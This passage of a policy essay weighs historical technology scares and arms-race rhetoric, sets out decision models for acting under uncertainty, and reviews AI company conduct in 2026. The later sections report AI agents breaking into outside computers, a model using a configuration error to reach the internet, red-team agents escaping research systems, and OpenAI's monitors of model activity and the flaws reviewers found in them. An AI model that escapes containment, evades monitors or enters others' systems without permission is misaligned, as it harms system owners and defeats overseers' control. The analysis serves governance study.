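Restrictions on research have the weakest precedent, because governments have usually found it easier to control equipment than ideas. Ambitious proposals may also be politically possible only briefly, as Hatz notes of the early nuclear era. For AI, that period might come only after chips and know-how have spread too widely to monitor.

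### What the comparisons leave out

Eleven cases are too few to show which conditions matter. If each of the five conditions is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and eleven cases can cover only about a third of them, so several explanations will fit equally well. The scores are also judgements, and a scorer who knows the outcomes may see a shared interest in a treaty that survived and overlook it in one that failed.

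Selection bias in how researchers choose cases is a more serious problem. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people already cite them in debates about AI. Such cases are useful for checking popular arguments, but they are probably more dramatic than most. Wasil and colleagues study agreements that governments made, which leaves out failed negotiations such as those over the Baruch Plan.

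Emery-Xu and colleagues also work from a list of treaties, but this somewhat strengthens their negative finding, because treaties are where one would expect to find an exception. They could still miss restraint that governments never wrote down.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that people never use, or never fully use, many of the technologies they invent, because of safety concerns, taboos or chance. The United States spent about 15 years trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. In 1977 it also ended its programme for digging with nuclear explosions, after 27 tests. Danger and public opposition contributed to both decisions, but comparative studies seldom count such cases.

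Leaving out technologies that governments dropped without much argument can make restraint look harder than it is. Suppose historians know of ten famous attempts at restraint, four of which failed, for a failure rate of 40 percent. If they then found 30 of these dropped technologies, the rate would fall to 10 percent. But many of those 30 might have been too expensive or not very good, like the nuclear aircraft. They would provide little evidence about restraint over a technology that every government and company wanted.

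Secret violations make restraint look more successful than it was. A researcher who scored the Biological Weapons Convention in 1988 could easily have missed the violations and called it a success, since the treaty had been in force for 13 years and no court or inspector had proved one. Some agreements that look successful today may also have been violated in secret.

A better study would choose its cases by a fixed rule before looking at the results, such as every new weapon that a particular government paid to develop in one decade. Researchers could then score the five conditions using only documents from before each outcome was known, as the British assessment allows for germ weapons. The archival work would be slow, and some of the most important files would still be secret.

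## What happens when the claim of a new era is wrong or serves the claimant?

Governments race for a technology, or restrain it, partly because someone has persuaded them that a new era is coming. That person may be mistaken, or may gain from being believed. These two problems need separate treatment because either can occur without the other.

### The German bomb

The scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project correctly believed that an atomic bomb was possible, but they also believed that Germany might be close to having one, and it wasn't. In a June 1942 memo, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes the memo on his blog, Restricted Data, and points out that Compton had no access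 to intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but it also supported the case for the larger programme that Compton wanted.

That same month, German leaders decided against a crash programme. Their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl tell this story in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) as a warning to people who now see arms races everywhere.

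The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any definite possibility remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, who noted that this discovery came eight months before the first American test.

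The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler. According to Wellerstein, he was the only one who did. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, reports Rotblat's account of why the others stayed. Some wanted to know whether the theory was right, some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though he published this more than forty years later.

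The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence in 1942 could have freed those resources and delayed nuclear weapons, but they accept that the scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew. That seems fair, but the later decision to continue is harder to defend on the original grounds. Groves wanted to rule out a German bomb completely, and no intelligence service could do that before Germany surrendered. Meanwhile, the aim shifted from deterring Germany to bombing Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

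### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was opening a "missile gap" and might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. American intelligence estimates of the Soviet force changed as follows.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or thought to exist around mid-1961 |
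|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500, some time between 1960 and 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the last of these estimates had found exactly four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. The declassified text gives the wider range in the table, but four is close to what historians now believe. Photographs from the first spy satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

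The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, made the highest estimate of Soviet missile numbers in August 1960. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Their estimate was still too high, but their rivalry with the Air Force may have made it more accurate. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" that autumn. When his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, the White House disowned the remark.

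The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, as well as 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. McNamara admitted in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans it would not have needed so large an arsenal. But much of the build-up went ahead after officials knew the truth, so the mistake can't explain all of it. General George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, later blamed the size of the two arsenals on fear, ignorance, greed and money as much as on theories of deterrence, in a speech quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

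The real imbalance was also dangerous. Most historians think Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was weak in long-range ones.

### Cheap power and nuclear digging

Forecasts for civilian nuclear power were wrong about the technology itself. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Many engineers in the industry were more cautious, and some historians think Strauss had fusion in mind. But official optimism lasted. In the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had just over a hundred by then.

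This optimism helped to justify special treatment. In 1957 Congress temporarily limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents to help it get started. It has repeatedly renewed the limit, most recently until 2065. Electricity companies also relied on the forecasts when they ordered reactors. The Congressional Budget Office later found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimates. In Washington State, a group of public utilities started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

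Nuclear power still became a large source of low-carbon electricity, so the error was about its price and speed rather than its usefulness. Project Plowshare, the American programme for digging with nuclear explosions, produced much less. It began in 1957 with Edward Teller's support, and its planners hoped to excavate harbours, a second Panama Canal and underground gas stores. The Sedan test of 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth in Nevada and spread fallout over several states. Three later tests released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it to households.

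In one early plan, the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed using nuclear explosives to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska, near the Iñupiat village of Point Hope. The harbour had no obvious customers, and ice would have closed it for most of the year. Villagers objected, and biologists the commission had hired warned that villagers could ingest fallout by eating caribou, which fed on lichen that collects it. The commission shelved the plan in 1962.

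Plowshare cost about $770 million over two decades. It also gave weapons laboratories an argument against a complete test ban, and gave India a precedent for calling its 1974 device peaceful.

### Who decides what counts as nuclear

The historian Gabrielle Hecht asks what people gain or lose when an institution treats something as part of the nuclear age, a status she calls "nuclearity" in *An elemental force* (2012). Radiation exists whether or not anyone measures it, but governments and agencies decide which mines, materials and jobs count as nuclear, and therefore which fall under special rules.

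South Africa changed its position on whether uranium production counted as nuclear activity as its interests changed. In 1957 it used its uranium production to win a seat on the board of the new IAEA. By the late 1960s it had other nuclear facilities to support its status and wanted to sell uranium freely, so it lobbied to keep mines outside the inspection system. The agency's 1968 rules left mines and ore-processing plants off the list of principal nuclear facilities, and its 1972 rules excluded ore from the material covered by safeguards.

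In 1974 Niger's president, Hamani Diori, made the opposite argument. He told France that uranium was no ordinary product, because France's standing as a nuclear power depended on it, and asked for a price that reflected this. French negotiators replied, using the agency's definitions, that uranium was a commodity with a market price. Diori lost power in a coup that April. His successor sold uranium directly to foreign buyers, including Iraq, which bought about 300 tons in 1981. In 1995 an American government report listed Niger as having no nuclear activities at all. In 2003 President Bush cited a supposed Iraqi attempt to buy African uranium as evidence that Iraq was seeking a bomb. The documents behind the story of 500 tons from Niger were forgeries.

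At the Mounana mine in Gabon, managers recorded radiation at up to 12 times the French limits. A new director then roughly tripled the permitted level, which reduced the number of workers over the limit from 56 in December 1969 to none by March 1970. Decades later, former miners with lung disease still struggled to show that their work had caused it, partly because Gabon had no cancer registry to compare their cases against.

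Hecht shows convincingly that states bargained over the definition. She links the inspection rules to the miners' health less convincingly, since the director in Gabon relied on guidelines from the International Labour Organization, and safeguards exist to detect diversion rather than to protect lungs. Beginning inspections after the mine also made technical sense, because ore needs a great deal of processing before anyone can make a bomb from it, though that does not justify weak protection for miners.

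The same question applies to any threshold for AI. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations covers a few large developers but leaves out a small program that an employer uses to reject job applicants. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly objects that officials draft risk templates for hypothetical systems while surveillance and automated weapons already harm people. Special rules for the largest models may still be right, but they don't justify neglecting systems below the threshold.

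### Talking a race into existence

A false claim about a rival can become true if both sides act on it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore treated talk of an AI race as a separate danger from an actual race. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings's point that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake. A country might spend heavily to match an ability its rival doesn't have.

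A small calculation shows when talk can do this. Suppose each of two governments most wants both to hold back, and least wants to hold back alone. Score the outcomes 4 if both hold back, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. If a government thinks its rival will race with probability p, it can expect:

holding back = 4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

racing = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

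Holding back is better for the government as long as p, its estimate of the probability that the rival will race, is below one half. A lobbyist who raises that estimate from 40 to 60 percent changes the government's best policy, even though nothing about the rival has changed. The rival then sees a new crash programme, raises its own estimate and starts racing too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does, so the lobbyist's claim would make no difference.

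Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story of an American race with China for AI dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story's stronger versions come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. One of his co-authors gives evidence for this in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

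"Fiction" is probably too strong. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, several of its companies say they want AGI, and its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. Published plans also can't rule out secret ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, claim more cautiously that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. Much of this dispute is about which race people mean, since China can compete hard to sell and use AI without rushing to build superintelligence.

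Cold War history only partly supports the fear that one side's talk drives the other's conduct. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated the arms race with the Soviet Union. After the missile gap, American analysts underestimated Soviet plans for much of the 1960s. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept adding them until it had more. So Beijing would not necessarily slow down if Washington stopped talking about a race.

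Talk of a race can still weaken people who want restraint. Transformer's article reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures.

### The charge against AI companies

Critics say AI companies proclaim a new era, and a race to control it, because they profit from both. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race with China a critical asset that wins American firms their government's patronage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to argue against rules at home. Grba (2025) complains more broadly that speculation about superintelligence feeds corporate rhetoric.

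The charge that such claims serve the claimant rests on specific cases. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay urging a trillion-dollar build-up to beat China, then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

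Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. They accept that some of the people involved believe what they say. Compton believed his own warning, which also served his programme.

Defenders reply that some companies ask for rules that would bind them. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. After lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Such requests deserve some weight, but how much depends on whom the rules would hurt. A licence can hurt small competitors more than a large company that can afford lawyers. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese rivals. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the limits misguided, though both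 companies say they want America to win.

Critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the organisations that shaped American chip controls. An interest alone is not enough to discredit a claim, because almost everyone has one.

A better approach is to ask how much more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false:

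new odds = old odds × (chance they say it if true ÷ chance they say it if false)

To take invented figures, suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is as dangerous as its maker says. If the company would make that claim 90 percent of the time when it was true and 80 percent of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the official's estimate only to about 22 percent. If an independent scientist would make the same claim 60 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, hearing it from the scientist instead should raise the estimate from 20 to 60 percent. A self-serving claim is therefore weak evidence, but it doesn't count against what is claimed.

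Claims about AI's dangers don't rest only on companies' word. Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk were independent of the industry, although AI researchers also gain status when their subject seems important. Events that hurt a company are stronger evidence of what AI agents can do than its announcements or product launches. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, brought OpenAI a lawsuit.

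### Checks for an outsider

An outsider usually can't inspect a secret laboratory or a rival's plans, but can still assess how much weight to give a claim that a new era has begun. A claim that does badly on the following checks may still be true, so an institution also has to consider the harm that could come from ignoring a real warning.

- Does the claim name evidence that would refute it, and a date? Compton's warning pointed to 1943, and when that year ended without a German bomb, officials had a reason to think again. Strauss promised cheap electricity to the next generation, which gave nobody a reason to reconsider soon.
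- Is there separate evidence about the technology and about the rival? The physicists were right about fission and wrong about Germany, and being right about the first gave their view of the second more authority than it deserved.
- Do people with opposite interests make similar estimates? A gap like the one between the Air Force and the Navy in 1960 should prompt officials to look for better evidence before they spend the money.
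- Does the claimant describe the technology in the same way when it is costly to do so? South Africa's uranium was nuclear when there was a board seat to win and ordinary when there were customers to find. A company that compares its model to a weapon when asking for money should accept the comparison when lawmakers discuss liability.
- Does the claim bind the person making it? Rotblat gave up his job when his reason for doing it disappeared. A company's promise to pause is worth more if outsiders can tell when it applies and the company can't cancel it alone. Anthropic's original promise failed the second part of that test in February 2026.

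## How should an institution act when it cannot be sure that the era is new?

Even after careful checks, an institution will usually have only a rough probability that a new era has begun, and it still has to decide what to do. It may change its conduct unnecessarily, as the United States partly did when it set out to close a missile gap that didn't exist. It may also change too late, as Britain did with asbestos. A factory inspector there reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but the country did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

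An institution that acts on weak evidence that an era is new will often act needlessly. Waiting for strong evidence makes this less likely but often means acting too late.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the timing is difficult. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, laws and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst thing about motor traffic was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commission had no evidence to justify planning for smog. By the time the smog was obvious, decades later, planners had built whole cities around the car.

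The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Szilárd foresaw a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission, and governments phased out CFCs after industry had relied on them for half a century. A technology is also not always easiest to control at the beginning. Governments took radical proposals for nuclear control seriously only after Hiroshima, and then for less than a year.

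Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct, where mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to reverse, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this is a reason to be slow about publishing a powerful model's weights, because a company can publish them later but can't take them back.

AI may also leave institutions less time between acting too early and acting too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress has tried for much longer than that to pass a general privacy law, without success.

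### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a real new era would bring a loss of 200, in billions of dollars or any other unit, if an institution did nothing. It has two alternatives:

- Act now. This costs 10 and averts 80 of the loss if the era is real.
- Prepare. This costs 1, and the institution then watches for a warning, which comes in 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of false ones. Acting on the warning costs 10 and averts 60, less than before because the institution starts later.

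If p is the probability that the era is real, the alternatives have these values compared with doing nothing:

acting now = 80p − 10

preparing = 0.8p × (60 − 10) − 0.1(1 − p) × 10 − 1 = 41p − 2

In the second line, the first term is the gain from true warnings, the next is the cost of false alarms, and the last is the cost of preparing. Doing nothing is best when p is below about 0.05, preparing is best when p is between about 0.05 and 0.21, and acting now is best when p is higher.

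If the warning instead comes in only 20 percent of real cases, preparing is worth 11p − 2 and is never the best choice. It is worth less than nothing until p reaches about 0.18, and by then acting now is worth more. The institution should do nothing if p is below 0.125 and act now if it is higher.

| Probability that the era is real | Act now | Prepare, if 80% of real cases give a warning | Prepare, if 20% do |
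|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −8.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.10 | −2.0 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |

Neither formula includes the loss of 200. Only the part of it that an action averts matters, so an advocate who shows that the stakes are enormous still has to show that acting now would help.

People who recommend waiting for more evidence are also assuming that real cases give a warning often enough. With these numbers, preparing can be the best choice only if more than 30 percent of them do. The warning needn't be conclusive. If p starts at 0.10 and the warning comes in 80 percent of real cases, receiving one raises p to about 0.47, which is more than enough to justify acting. The warning can also come fairly late, because preparing can still be the best choice if the later action averts only 30 instead of 60.

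### Precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. The calculation above is compatible with this principle because it doesn't require certainty either. However, the principle doesn't specify how probable the danger must be to justify acting.

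Under a stricter version, an institution chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, it would lose 200 by doing nothing, 201 by preparing if no warning came, and 130 by acting now (the cost of 10 plus the 120 that acting can't avert). It would therefore act now even if p were one in a thousand, when the expected value of doing so is almost −10.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution gives no guidance, because precautions have dangers of their own. In the 1976 swine flu programme, for example, the vaccine paralysed some people. A defender of strict precaution can reply that some losses are so large and permanent that no institution should accept even a small chance of them. That argument is serious when the possible loss is human extinction, but the defender would still have to compare the dangers on both sides, since a badly designed international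 authority could also do permanent harm.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They accept that AI is important, but argue that a new ability has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. This process is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, society will usually see problems coming in time to respond.

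"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without knowing exactly what form it will take. Better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection help whether or not AI turns out to be revolutionary. The paper opposes non-proliferation because confining powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

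In the worked example, this means that acting now does more damage if no new era has begun. Suppose the loss in that case is 30 instead of 10. Acting now is then worth 100p − 30, and preparing is best for any p between about 0.05 and 0.47. A government could think there was a 40 percent chance of a new era and still be right to hold back from drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dislike the calculation, because they think nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably enough to base policy on them. But with a range this wide, the government doesn't need to know p exactly.

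OpenAI's response to its incidents partly supports their view. It isolated risky work from the internet, reduced access privileges and patched software, all familiar security measures. But it also began inspecting models' internal activity for signs of unauthorised behaviour, which has no close equivalent in protecting an electricity grid.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the 80 months between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima would have shrunk to eight months.

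Many people hope that advanced AI will help solve the problems it creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions can leave some questions until AI can help, but they think others need work sooner. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power before better advice is available, and the first countries to exploit space might gain advantages that later agreements could not undo. They want governments to start on such questions now, and to bring AI into their own decision-making early enough to keep up.

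The argument for acting early is strongest if a warning would come too late to be useful. Suppose a warning still comes in 80 percent of real cases, but acting on it averts only 20 units of harm. Preparing to act on a warning is then worth 9p − 2, where p is the probability that the era is new, and is never the best choice. This doesn't make every early measure worthwhile. Training officials to understand AI is useful even without a warning, but a treaty on digital minds could lock today's misunderstandings into law.

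The two pairs of authors disagree a good deal about what AI will do but less about cheap measures. Narayanan and Kapoor could support most measures to improve a government's expertise and information about AI. The disagreement becomes serious when a measure is expensive or hard to reverse, such as restricting who may train a powerful model.

### Planning for many futures

Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, helped develop robust decision-making, a method for planning without first agreeing on how likely each future is. Analysts test each option under a wide range of assumptions, look for one that does reasonably well under most of them, and identify the conditions that would make it fail. Water agencies have used the method to plan for an uncertain climate.

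One common measure is regret, which is how far an option's value falls short of the best option's under the same assumptions. Suppose officials agree only that p is between 0 and 0.3. With the original numbers, the largest regret for each option is as follows.

| Option | If 80% of real cases give a warning | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14 | 14 |
| Prepare | 3.7 | 12.7 |
| Act now | 10 | 10 |

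The most robust option is to prepare if warnings are reliable and to act now if they are rare. Officials who can't agree on whether a new era has begun could therefore make progress by studying how often they would get a warning, which is easier to answer.

RAND and the Long Run Institute tried combining this kind of planning with history at a one-day workshop in June 2024, described in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025). The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They read two scenarios set in 2045 in which AI had helped people flourish, one much more decentralised than the other. They then worked backwards to describe how each future might have come about, a method called backcasting. Historical case studies of machines that displaced workers, the spread of electricity, and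 late nineteenth-century monopolies were meant to keep the discussion realistic and to remind participants how much societies can change.

The workshop produced sensible but general proposals, such as more flexible regulation and closer attention to monopolies. Lempert and colleagues present it as a pilot and accept that a future workshop should be designed to measure whether the history helped. The pilot's scenarios deliberately left out catastrophe. Backcasting from good futures can show which policies are compatible with several of them, but a plan meant to be robust must also be tested against some bad ones.

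### Choosing a trigger

An institution can prepare rather than just wait by choosing a trigger, a condition that obliges it to change its conduct. It must decide what to measure, what level matters and what it will do at that level. It also needs somebody to judge whether the level has been reached, preferably someone who would not lose money by saying that it has.

Makrehchi's five tests for a break with the past could serve as triggers for action, but they lack thresholds. A regulator could make his test of oversight more exact by counting, each quarter, the confirmed cases in which a company's AI entered other people's computers without permission. If the count rose for two quarters running, the company would have to suspend training that uses internet access until an outside auditor reported that the company had fixed the cause. A company could keep its count low by not looking for incidents,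 so the rule would also have to require companies to search for them.

OpenAI adopted a more precise trigger in 2026. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated AI investigators. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

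This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as strict precaution would, but a false alarm causes fairly little disruption because staff may need to stop only one activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The rule applies inside one company, and outsiders can't see how often staff obey it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains much larger triggers, such as the level at which a model's hacking ability counts as critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached those triggers. OpenAI wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, which is a good reason to rewrite it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new trigger is better or just more convenient for the company, and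 Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause in February of that year. A company could reduce suspicion by keeping the old trigger in force until an independent reviewer had compared it with the new one.

### Conduct that changed in 2026

Several AI companies did change their conduct during the year, mostly after their systems had already broken into other people's computers.

| Change | What triggered it | Whom it bound | Who could check it | Position by December 2026 |
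|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs of critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | Ended in August |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic's pause | Break-ins during security tests | Anthropic and its outside testers | Mainly Anthropic | Ended around 1 September |
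| Amodei's essay | His judgement that AI was starting to improve itself | Only companies that made promises | Evaluators the companies admit | No known agreement on pace |
| White House accord | No stated condition | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors the companies hire | First deadlines still ahead |

### OpenAI's two pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, along with four other services OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually resumed the work. On 7 August, it decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability.

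OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*, but continued smaller runs and tests. The pause was limited, though OpenAI reported that the security work as a whole had caused great cost and delay.

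On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to company statements quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI added that it had found no easy way for the agents to do this while staying hidden from its monitors.

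The September pause was therefore useful despite lasting only 11 days. A pause can be short if it lasts until the necessary repairs are finished, and the biologists' moratorium of 1974 was also meant to be temporary. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements could not have known whether the pause was still in force.

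Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, conducted a trial review inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and talk to some technical staff but had to use company devices and be escorted. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive parts of the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers found flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has since patched them, but the reviewers have not verified this. The review was more than most companies have allowed, but it ended before the September pause began.

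### Anthropic's missed warnings

Anthropic's pause began after it reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. These happened during security tests with some of the models' safeguards deliberately turned off, and a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests. Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

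At the end of August, Anthropic said it would resume testing, with new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers to security work and planned a review by METR, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports.

These incidents are some of the best available evidence on how often a warning comes. The earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar. Anthropic began the review that found it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. A few missed incidents can't establish whether warnings come closer to 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, but they are a reason not to assume that a company's own tests will catch most problems.

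One company's honesty can help another. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic to search its records, so a legal duty to report incidents could give everybody a better chance of being warned, with little burden. A voluntary system may produce too few reports because each company bears the embarrassment of its own.

Some preparation doesn't depend on a warning. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for protecting models from theft, preventing misuse, keeping models under control and proposing policy. Outsiders can compare these goals with what the company did, but a missed goal doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

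### An essay and a letter

Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to having outside evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

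The essay offered a judgement about AI but did not oblige any company to slow down once AI could do a given share of its research. The promise about evaluators is the easiest part to check, because METR or another group can say publicly whether a company let it in. The essay did not lead to the trial at OpenAI, which had finished a month earlier.

Coordinating on pace is harder, because companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. By late October plaintiffs had sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies might use safety to win rules that keep competitors out. A government could resolve much of this by setting the limits itself or by giving companies a narrow exemption that lets them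 agree on limits.

Employees may be able to see that a company has ignored its own trigger when outsiders cannot. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". The letter followed reports that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

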